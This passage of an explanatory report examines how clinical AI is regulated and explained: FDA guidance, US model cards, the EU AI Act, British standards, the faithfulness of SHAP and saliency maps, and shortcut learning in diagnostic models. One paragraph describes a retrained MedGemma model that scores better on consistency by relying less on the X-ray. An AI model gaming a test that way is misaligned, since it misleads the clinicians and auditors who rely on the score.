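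Another example is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, which its developer trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It fails the fourth criterion for three reasons. The doctor can't tell which information it takes from the record or the radiologist's report. The developer gives no details about the independence of the development and validation data, such as how the cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity. And the doctor isn't told about the key variables that influenced the recommendation.

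Answering the last of these objections requires information about the model's logic. A generalized additive model could supply the key variables exactly, but boosted trees or a neural network would need a post-hoc explanation. The guidance does not specify how accurate that explanation must be.

### Decisions too urgent to review

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, however good its explanation is. The FDA reasons that the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. Urgency also increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion.

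Small changes in purpose can change how the FDA treats a program. In one of its examples, a program predicts a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for this program, but it does intend to regulate, as a device, a program with the same functions that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Similarly, the FDA would not regulate a program that sorts patients with chronic back pain into care pathways, but it would regulate one that does this for acute back pain after an injury.

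The FDA's guidance explicitly classifies software as a device if it detects sepsis or stroke and alerts a professional. It names no products, but the Epic Sepsis Model fits this description. The model's first version was easier to read than its second, but by the FDA's reasoning this doesn't affect the exemption, because a nurse responding to an alert has no time to study either version. So in urgent care the FDA's position is close to London's, since somebody has to check the system before the emergency.

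The reasoning is weaker where it assumes that professionals with enough time will properly review the basis for the software's recommendations. The guidance cites a 2004 aeronautics conference paper for the effect of urgency, but no evidence that doctors who have time and a good explanation avoid relying primarily on the software. Classifying software as a device does not guarantee strong evidence either, since Abulibdeh and colleagues found few AI devices with trials of patient-centred outcomes.

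### The American label for predictive tools

A separate federal rule covers decision support inside electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for health record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the National Law Review.

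The HTI-1 rule requires certified software to show users "source attributes", which are facts about where a decision support tool came from. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists four that earlier rules required: a bibliographic citation, the developer, the source of funding, and the dates of release and revision. HTI-1 added whether the tool uses particular data about demographics, social circumstances or health status. Users must be able to see the information in plain language, on the screen or through a link.

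Developers of predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts and readmission scores, have a longer list of attributes to explain. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, counts 31, which have applied since January 2025. They include the tool's intended use and patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance, and plans for maintenance and monitoring. People often call this list a "model card". Developers also have to manage the tool's risks.

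A model card can help an auditor find the right question to ask, even though it doesn't let anyone follow the model's calculations. For example, a hospital could have learned from a description of the training data that Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis.

The federal requirement for model cards is about to end. ONC finalised a rule called HTI-5 on 26 October 2026, and *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it eliminates the AI model cards for decision support. The rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), has a publication date of 28 October and takes effect 60 days later, on 27 December, with some amendments following on 1 January 2027. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* scheduled the decision support change for the rule's effective date.

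ONC originally proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven, which Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes as a significant retreat from the planned overhaul. However, ONC did not keep the model card requirement.

The law firm Reed Smith reports that ONC made its proposal because nobody had shown that the cards were clinically useful and because the White House wanted less regulation of AI. The lack of evidence is a fair concern, since the cards can't help if nobody reads them. However, the full list of attributes had applied for less than a year when ONC proposed to drop it in December 2025, so there had been little time to study its effects.

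Vendors can still publish model cards, and hospitals can ask for the same information in their contracts. A large hospital system has a reasonable chance of getting it. A small rural hospital that depends on one vendor for all its records has much less bargaining power and is less likely to have staff who could test the tool.

Voluntary guidance partly fills the gap. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI. It advises healthcare organisations, rather than developers, to put someone in charge of AI, obtain information from vendors about testing and known risks, check that a tool suits their own patients, monitor it in use, and report safety incidents confidentially. It also covers telling patients about the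 use of AI. Most of this concerns test results and records, and a hospital could follow all of it while using a system whose logic nobody there can understand.

### The European Union's AI Act

In the European Union, explanation will be a legal duty for most AI medical devices. The AI Act places its main requirements on "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and if device law requires assessment by an outside organisation, called a notified body. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the vast majority of AI devices meet this test, including clinical decision support that counts as a device. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may not.

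Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops or sells a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. For clinical AI, this is usually a hospital or clinic. All the articles in the table are binding law, but the four that matter most for devices do not apply yet.

| Article | Who explains to whom | What they have to supply | Main type of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, technical documentation | Provider to authorities and notified bodies | A file on the system's design, data, tests and changes | General logic, test results and records |
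| 12, record-keeping | Provider builds the logging into the system | Automatic logs throughout the system's life | Records |
| 13, transparency | Provider to deployer | Instructions for use, including accuracy and limits | Test results |
| 14, human oversight | Provider to the people who oversee the system | Means to monitor, interpret, override and stop it | Practical understanding |
| 86, right to explanation | Deployer to the person affected | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | An account of one decision |

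Article 11 of the amended EU AI Act requires the provider to complete the technical file before the system goes on sale and then keep it up to date. A medical device needs only one file to cover both the AI Act and device law. Annex IV lists what the file must contain, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". The provider must also describe the main design choices and assumptions, what the system is designed to optimise, and the relevance of the different parameters. The file must also include version details, the origin of the training data, signed and dated test reports, and the changes made over the system's life.

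Annex IV comes closer than the other European rules to requiring readable logic. Suppose a company submitted the pneumonia model to a notified body with the documentation Annex IV requires. If the model was a generalized additive model, the file could include the graph in which asthma lowers the predicted risk of death, and a medically trained assessor would probably question it. If it was a neural network, the company could truthfully describe its general logic as a network trained to predict death from 46 inputs, and the assessor would learn nothing about asthma. Under Article 11, the file is for authorities and notified bodies, so the article gives hospitals no right to see it.

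*Article 12* requires logs that help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor both the product after sale and its operation in use. It lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. For the apixaban assistant, it doesn't mention the guideline version, the retrieved passage, or the doctor's response, which are all part of the minimum record that Xu proposes. A provider could reasonably argue that some of these are unnecessary. Technical standards would normally settle such details, but they are late.

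*Article 13* requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state its intended purpose, its tested accuracy, and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or endanger health. They must also describe planned changes, maintenance and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. The provider has to describe the system's ability to help explain its output only "where applicable", and its performance in particular groups only "when appropriate".

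How much of a system's logic this article requires developers to explain depends on what it means to interpret an output. On a looser reading, a nurse could interpret a sepsis score of 37 by knowing that about a fifth of patients with that score have sepsis. This requires good calibration data from the nurse's own hospital, but no knowledge of the model's weights. On a stricter reading, the nurse would also need to know why this patient scored 37. The conditional wording about explanations allows for systems that can't explain individual outputs, which suggests that the looser reading is correct.

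Article 14 deals most directly with unexpected recommendations. The people who oversee a system must understand its capacities and limitations well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard it, or stop the system safely. The provider has to help them remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that such awareness is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can warn doctors against relying too much on the apixaban assistant, but it can't give a busy doctor more than nine seconds to review a dose.

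### The patient's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, which deals with areas such as employment, education and essential public services. Medical devices are classed as high-risk under Annex I instead, so the right does not cover most clinical AI.

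Annex III does cover some clinical AI, including systems that prioritise patients in emergency care, so a patient could sometimes ask a hospital to explain a triage decision. The hospital would have to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but it could do so without knowing how the model calculated its score.

Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, takes this to mean mainly the EU's data protection law. But that law's rules on automated decisions mainly cover decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A doctor who considers an AI's recommendation and then chooses the treatment has usually made the decision, so the patient may have no right to an explanation of the AI under either law. The patient can still ask the doctor for the medical reasons, as with any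 treatment.

The EU has binding rules on explanation, as Parchmann and colleagues say, but for clinical AI those rules mainly benefit hospitals and regulators.

### Devices stay under the Act, but not until 2028

Device manufacturers tried to avoid complying with two sets of rules. According to Taylor Wessing, trade associations including MedTech Europe wanted device law alone to cover AI in medical devices. The European Parliament supported moving devices to a section of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. Negotiators rejected this in a political agreement on 7 May 2026. They kept devices under the Act's high-risk rules but postponed those rules from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

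The agreement is now law. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member states, approved the text on 29 June. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force three days later. The final text moves machinery out of the stricter section of Annex I but leaves medical devices there. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities.

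As of December 2026, device manufacturers do not yet have to comply with Articles 11 to 14 of the AI Act, but existing device law still applies. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* advises companies that the delay gives them more time but does not materially reduce the work.

Some of that work may still become unnecessary. The regulation requires the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it can limit the requirements in Articles 11 to 14 of the AI Act because device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission may not lower the overall level of protection. In December 2025 it also proposed a revision of device law that would leave the AI Act only a limited role for medical devices. If that proposal succeeds, the duties in the table may reach hospitals in a different form.

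Older products have a longer-lasting exemption. If a company sells the first unit of a hip fracture detector in July 2028, it can keep selling that model after August without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in some state-run hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For other products, the exemption gives companies a reason to put off major redesigns, even ones that would make a system safer. Hospitals could therefore be using devices without the new documentation and logs well into the 2030s.

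### Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The MHRA regulates clinical AI under general device law, and the transparency guidance it wrote with the FDA and the Canadian regulator is voluntary. Experts' requests at the MHRA's AI Airlock workshop on OncoFlow do not bind manufacturers either, though they may influence later rules.

Manufacturers can also use BS/AAMI 34971, which gives guidance on applying ISO 14971, the general risk standard for medical devices, to machine learning. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer identifies what could go wrong, estimates each risk, reduces it and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This approach can allow opaque systems, because a company that can't explain its model could reduce the risk in other ways, such as by testing the model more widely, restricting its use or adding a human check.

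England's NHS has two binding clinical safety standards for health software, whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy the software. Both require a hazard log and a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the software is safe enough for its purpose. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, oversees the work.

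These standards call for an explanation of why a system is safe to use, which doesn't always require explaining how it works. For the diabetes system, a hospital could list "recommendation follows superseded guidance" as a hazard, then record the possible harm, the control (such as a check whenever NICE publishes an update) and the person responsible. That entry would be useful whether the system was rule-based or a language model. But somebody has to think of the hazard first, and nobody would have thought of the asthma effect without looking at the data or the model.

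British policy may also change. In September 2025 the MHRA launched the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on a new regulatory framework.

### International guidance on traceability

The World Health Organization (WHO) lists transparency and explainability among the ethical principles for health AI that it published in 2021. Its 2023 guidance on regulation recommends that developers document a system's intended purpose, datasets, reference standards and performance measures, along with any departures from the original plan and later updates, so that others can trace how the system developed. WHO's guidance does not bind governments or companies.

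FUTURE-AI, a set of guidelines that an international group of experts published in the *BMJ* in 2025, is also voluntary. One of its six principles is traceability, which covers both development and daily use. Under this principle, developers and hospitals should manage risks throughout a system's life, document the system, check the quality of its inputs and outputs, log its use, audit and update it periodically, and make someone accountable for it. The periodic audit is the most useful of these measures when medical guidance changes, because even a complete log of outdated recommendations protects patients only if someone examines it.

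FUTURE-AI treats explainability as a separate principle. It advises developers to ask users whether they need explanations and what kind, then to evaluate the explanations with those users. The FDA's fourth criterion and Articles 11 to 14 of the AI Act call for various kinds of explanation, but neither explicitly requires anyone to test whether an explanation is faithful to the system it describes.

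## Whether explanations are accurate and find faults that testing misses

An unfaithful explanation could lead an auditor to look for a fault that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Researchers disagree about how far to trust post-hoc explanations. They also disagree about whether auditors need them, since a good performance test might find the same faults.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

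Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, now a standard explanation method for tables of patient data. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and gives each input a number of points, so that the average plus all the points equals the prediction for one patient. The points are Shapley values, which come from a formula in game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players:

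φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the number of points for input i, and n is the number of inputs. The sum covers every group S of the other inputs, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the average prediction for someone who knows only the inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when input i joins the group, and the first bracket is the weight of that change in the average.

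Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of serious bleeding from whether they take warfarin and whether their doctor has prescribed trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Suppose also that half of all patients take each drug, and that those who take one are no more or less likely to take the other.

| Predicted risk of bleeding | No antibiotic | Antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| No warfarin | 2% | 2% |
| Warfarin | 4% | 16% |

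The average of the four predictions is 6%. Among patients on warfarin the average is 10%, and among patients on the antibiotic it is 9%. For a patient on both drugs, the prediction is 16%. With two inputs, each weight in the formula is ½:

- Warfarin: ½ × (10 − 6) + ½ × (16 − 9) = 5.5 points
- Antibiotic: ½ × (9 − 6) + ½ × (16 − 10) = 4.5 points

The total is correct, since 6 + 5.5 + 4.5 = 16. Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values combine this property with two others: an absent input gets no points, and an input never loses points if the model changes but still relies on it at least as much as before.

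A doctor could still misread the result, because the added risk comes from taking the two drugs together and SHAP has divided it between them. Stopping the antibiotic would lower this patient's predicted risk from 16% to 4%, a fall of 12 points rather than 4.5. In a patient who doesn't take warfarin, stopping the antibiotic wouldn't change the predicted risk.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a similar problem. A plot of the SHAP values for age can look stable across similar patients but misrepresent how the prediction changes when only age changes. The values recover that change exactly for additive models such as GAMs, but these are the models for which SHAP is least needed.

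SHAP can still be useful for debugging. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) breaks down the prediction for one randomly chosen patient. The type of chest pain lowered the predicted risk by 0.15 on the probability scale, and the slope of one part of the heart tracing raised it by 0.14. An auditor who found this prediction strange would know which two entries to check first. SHAP describes associations in the model, so the breakdown doesn't show that this type of chest pain protects anyone. If SHAP had been applied to one of the 1990s pneumonia networks, it might well have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk, which would have been an accurate explanation of a dangerous model.

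### When two inputs carry the same information

Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average prediction among patients who share the known values. This average is hard to compute, so many versions of SHAP assume that the inputs vary independently, although medical measurements often vary together.

For example, suppose a model uses creatinine and ignores the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which laboratories calculate largely from creatinine. One patient's high creatinine raises the predicted risk from an average of 10% to 20%. Under the original definition, each input gets credit for 5 percentage points of the increase, because anyone who knows the eGFR can work out the creatinine. If the software assumes the inputs are independent, creatinine gets credit for all 10.

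An auditor who wants to know what the model uses needs the second answer. But to produce it, the software has to run the model on impossible patients, such as one with very high creatinine and a healthy eGFR. Many models behave unpredictably on such cases. When a model uses both creatinine and eGFR, SHAP may divide the credit between them arbitrarily, as *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* warns.

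The values can also depend on which patients happened to be in the data. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* reports that they can vary substantially when researchers resample complex cancer records or study rare outcomes. The paper recommends grouping closely related inputs and reporting a range for each value. By contrast, *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer Disease* (2026) found that the most important inputs stayed largely the same across models and between diagnosis and prognosis. That is evidence of stability, which is easier to achieve than faithfulness, since a method that always ranked age first would be perfectly stable even if the model ignored age.

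### Saliency maps and the randomization test

The heat maps that developers supply for X-rays are also called saliency maps. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures for each pixel how much the model's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, works from one of the network's last layers and highlights broader regions. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values along the way.

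*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of such methods. A network's weights contain everything it has learned, so scrambling them should change any map that describes the network. In the first test, the researchers replaced the weights with random values one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and compared each new map with the original. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

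Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and a method that combines it with Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed even when the network's weights were entirely random. Some of these maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without any training.

Integrated gradients adds up gradients as a blank image gradually turns into the real one. In one example, its map still showed a bird after the researchers had scrambled several layers. The map looked convincing, but its positive and negative values no longer matched the original, and the measured correlation had fallen to about zero.

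*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's results depend on the task. It used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, so the region a good map should highlight was known. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some tasks. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is accurate, because it shows that the map depends on the model's weights but not that it highlights the right region.

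### Faithfulness tests on medical images

A more direct test removes the parts of the image that a map ranks highest and measures how quickly the model loses confidence. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) applied this test to seven explanation methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. It compared replacing the removed parts with three fixed values (black, white and the darkest value in the image) and attention masking, which leaves a patch out of the network's calculation. The table gives the average confidence over the whole removal process for some of the methods. Lower numbers mean a more faithful map.

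| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the image | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best map does hardly better than a random order, and HiResCAM does slightly worse. With attention masking, every map in the table clearly beats a random order, so a vendor could truthfully report either set of results. The results probably differ because black patches look like nothing in the training data and so disrupt the network's output wherever they are placed.

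The maps' appearance was again a poor guide to how well the methods scored. In the malignant scan the researchers show, every map made for that diagnosis highlighted the lesion, but the methods' scores differed widely. The network was right in only 57% of 116 test cases, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to stronger models.

Results are worse for vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) divided chest X-rays into up to 256 squares, covered each square in turn with grey, and measured how much the model's answer changed. They compared these measurements with maps of the model's attention, the internal weights that control how much each part of the image contributes to the next step. If the maps were faithful, covering the most highlighted squares would change the answer most.

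The correlation was slightly negative, from −0.05 to −0.17, for three versions of the medical model MedGemma and for Qwen3-VL, a general model. On a second set of X-rays, it was about +0.06 for the MedGemma versions. Neither result would justify showing the maps to a doctor. A third model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time. A map highlighting the heart would have suggested that LLaVA-RAD had based its answer on the heart, when it had barely used the image. An auditor can discover this without an explanation method by asking the same questions without the X-ray.

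Sadanandan and Behzadan also report that two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed their checks, so they attribute the vision-language models' failures to the maps rather than the tests. The contrast is smaller than this suggests, because one of the classifiers placed 21% of its map inside the areas that radiologists had outlined, about the same as the best vision-language model. Overlap with those outlines also doesn't measure faithfulness, because if a model detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs, a faithful map should fall outside the radiologist's outline.

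*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) proposes a way around this problem. Its method edits the outlined region and keeps only the cases in which the edit changes the model's answer. Researchers then know that the region mattered, so they can fairly penalize a map that misses it.

### Written reasoning

Language models can also produce written explanations, such as the fictional apixaban assistant's "One criterion met (age)". Xu objected that such text is just another output. An auditor could test it by changing one fact at a time. If raising the recorded weight from 58 kg to 85 kg changed neither the dose nor the stated reason, the assistant probably wasn't using the weight. If the dose changed but the stated reason still mentioned only age, the explanation would be unfaithful.

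Studies of medical models have more often checked whether the reasoning is medically correct. In one study, reported by Healthcare in Europe, physicians found that a model often made mistakes when it described an image and explained its diagnosis, even when the diagnosis was right. In one photograph, two lesions on a patient's arm appeared at different angles, so the model failed to recognise that the same condition could have caused both.

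A wrong explanation beside a right answer is suspicious, but it doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful. The model may have reached the answer another way, or it may have reported its actual reasoning, including an error that didn't affect the answer. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, argues that common performance measures give little insight into how these models reach their answers and that researchers have neglected the question. Until more researchers run tests like the one on weight, auditors have no good grounds for treating a medical model's written reasoning as a record of how it works.

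### Features inside the model

Some researchers examine the model's internal activity instead of relying on the explanations it generates. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents one layer's activity as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can name.

Sadanandan and Behzadan describe such a result for MedGemma, which sometimes changes its answer when someone rewords the question. Companion work traced this behaviour to one feature in layer 17. Retraining a small set of weights in layers 15 to 19 then made the answers more consistent. Advocates of looking inside models hope for results like this, because the researchers found a suspected cause and used it to choose a repair.

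The repair did not make the heat maps noticeably more faithful. The share of attention inside the radiologists' boxes was 8.5%, compared with 8.7% in the original model. Retraining across all 34 layers reduced the inconsistency further, but that version gave the same answer without the image up to 77.9% of the time. A model can become more consistent by relying less on the X-ray, and it would then score higher on a test of consistency alone. The feature also explains only one behaviour of one fairly small model, so work of this kind is still far from fully explaining to an auditor how a medical model processes an image.

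### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the hospital

Imperfect explanations have helped researchers find serious faults. Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks had learned.

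The researchers had reason to be suspicious because the 408 positive training images came from scientific articles and websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American institution. Any difference between the two sources, such as the style of the letters marking left and right, therefore perfectly separated sick patients from healthy ones. The researchers call this worst-case confounding. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that it lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

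The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem. The original networks also had it when the researchers counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray.

External validation had therefore exposed the fault but left several possible causes, which saliency maps narrowed down. The maps highlighted the lungs in some images, and the left and right markers, the bottom corners or the shoulders in others. These maps alone would have been weak evidence, because the researchers made them with an extension of integrated gradients, a method whose maps can look convincing on a scrambled network.

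They then tested the suspected features directly. When they swapped the markers of one positive and one negative X-ray, the log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive set, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

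External validation can also miss such faults. The difference in shoulder position also existed in the Spanish data, so a network that relied on it would have kept some of its accuracy there. DeGrave and colleagues infer that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of the disease. This estimate is plausible, though not a measurement, and it suggests that a good score at a second hospital doesn't prove a model is sound.

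Heat maps can also miss shortcuts. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) found in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray, which depend on the machine and its settings, can act as shortcuts in COVID-19 data. Contrast is a property of the whole image, so no highlighted region could reveal that a model relied on it.

### Skin cancer classifiers and generated images

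Counterfactual images can show faults that have no single location. A counterfactual image is a real picture altered so that the model gives a different answer. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used such images to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. Two of the five were publicly available smartphone apps.

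The audit worked as follows:

1. For each classifier, the researchers trained generative models to alter a photograph so that the classifier would rate it as more benign or more malignant. They designed the training to discourage changes that made no difference to the classifier.
2. They discarded pairs with visible defects and pairs in which the classifier's answer did not change as intended.
3. Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of benign and malignant versions, in random order and without knowing which was which. They described every difference in their own words.
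4. The researchers counted how often each difference appeared, and in which direction it pushed each classifier.

Many of the findings were reassuring. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and it usually pushed the answer towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. But the classifiers also responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and how pink the whole picture was. A pinker picture pushed the answer towards benign for one classifier, DeepDerm, and towards malignant for another, Scanoma.

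The researchers checked the effect of colour without generated images by shifting the tint of 20,260 photographs and running all five classifiers again. The predictions moved in the directions that the counterfactuals had suggested, by up to 0.17 for DeepDerm. The researchers had no reliable way to add or remove most other features, such as a pigment pattern, so the findings about those features depend more on the generative models.

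External testing had already revealed a problem, as none of the five performed satisfactorily on 282 photographs from Stanford clinics. But those patients had more varied skin tones and rarer diseases than the patients in the training data, and the lighting was different, so no one could tell from a low score which difference was responsible. A clinic with cameras like those used for the training data might also have seen good results until it bought new ones.

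In the audit, the classifiers' predictions shifted towards melanoma when the skin around a lesion looked darker, especially for one classifier trained only on light skin. The generative models could not separate skin tone from dim lighting, so the researchers don't know whether the classifiers respond to dark skin or to dim lighting. They consider both possibilities worrying.

Explanations of why a classifier learned a shortcut can be even more speculative. Roxana Daneshjou, a senior author on the audit, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. In the audit's magnified images, however, hair usually pushed the answer towards *benign*. Testing her suggestion would require the training data.

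The method also requires more access than most auditors have. The researchers had to train ten generative models, and they could not examine several other well-known classifiers because their developers declined to share the weights. Liu and colleagues' view that black-box testing gives most of the benefit of a white-box audit is probably right for finding weak subgroups, but it looks less convincing for finding a dependence on colour or skin texture that nobody has thought to test.

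### A risk score that predicted cost

A 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that selected patients with complex needs for extra care. The key piece of information in the study was neither a weight nor a heat map. *Digital health promotion* reports the main finding, that the algorithm gave Black patients the same level of risk as less sick white patients.

The researchers saw this disparity by comparing patients' risk scores with their health, separately for each race. It arose because the developers had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of a patient's care, assuming that sicker patients cost more. Black patients in the United States have often had less access to care, so their care had cost less. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that a better training target would have raised the share of Black patients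 receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

External validation would have caught the fault only if the validators had measured health. If they had compared predicted costs with actual costs at ten other hospitals, the algorithm might have passed at all ten. Breaking the results down by race would not have helped either, so long as the outcome was still cost. The validators would have been more likely to think of measuring health if they had known that the algorithm predicted cost.

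Readable weights might not have revealed the fault. An auditor who saw that high past spending raised the score could have found this sensible, since sick people tend to cost more to treat. The fault was in a choice the developers made before training, which one line of documentation could have disclosed. Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis was similar.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The percentages may therefore differ elsewhere, but the lesson about training targets applies more widely. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* now has auditors check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

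### Whether an audit has to test the explanations too

In *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026) describe a dilemma for auditors over whether a system can satisfy the rules merely by displaying an explanation, or whether someone must show that its explanations are accurate, stable and medically plausible. Researchers have often only displayed explanations. In *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, Di Martino and Delmastro (2022) found several health studies that applied explanation methods without assessing the results at all.

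How much validation an explanation needs depends on how the auditor uses it. Even an unreliable saliency map can be useful for choosing what to test. The COVID-19 researchers used saliency maps this way, and then swapped the markers. If the maps had been wrong, the swaps would have had no unusual effect, and the researchers would have lost some time.

An explanation offered as evidence that a system is safe should meet a stricter standard. Suppose the maker of the hip fracture detector shows a hospital 200 heat maps, all centred on the hip. The maps count in the detector's favour only if they would have looked different had the detector relied on something else. A breakdown on a doctor's screen should meet the same standard, because the doctor has no time to run experiments and, as Ghassemi and colleagues warned, may be falsely reassured by it.

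An explanation method should be tested with a deliberately planted fault, rather than required to produce medically plausible results. A method that always produced plausible results would have hidden the asthma effect and the left and right markers. The developer could add a small mark to the X-rays of broken hips, train a copy of the detector until it depends on the mark, and check whether the heat maps highlight it. If they don't, the hospital should disregard the 200 maps. Few hospitals can retrain a vendor's model, so the developer or an independent laboratory with access to the training process would have to run this test.

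## Whether clinicians shown the logic catch more errors

Even a faithful explanation protects a patient from bad advice only if the person who reads it rejects the advice. Experiments give little support to the assumption behind the FDA's fourth criterion and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act that clinicians are more likely to reject bad advice when they can see the basis for it. Explanations often make people follow correct advice more, but they seldom help people reject wrong advice, and some kinds make people more likely to accept it.

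### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when the doctor approved twice the correct dose of apixaban. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, a nurse who relies on sepsis alerts may overlook a sick patient whose score stayed below the threshold. Explanations are poorly suited to preventing omissions, because a system that gives no alert usually gives no explanation either.

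Most experiments provide advice on every case, so they mainly measure errors of commission. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated and made many mistakes, so the size of the drop may differ in practice.

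### The Jabbour trial

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians recognise a biased model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

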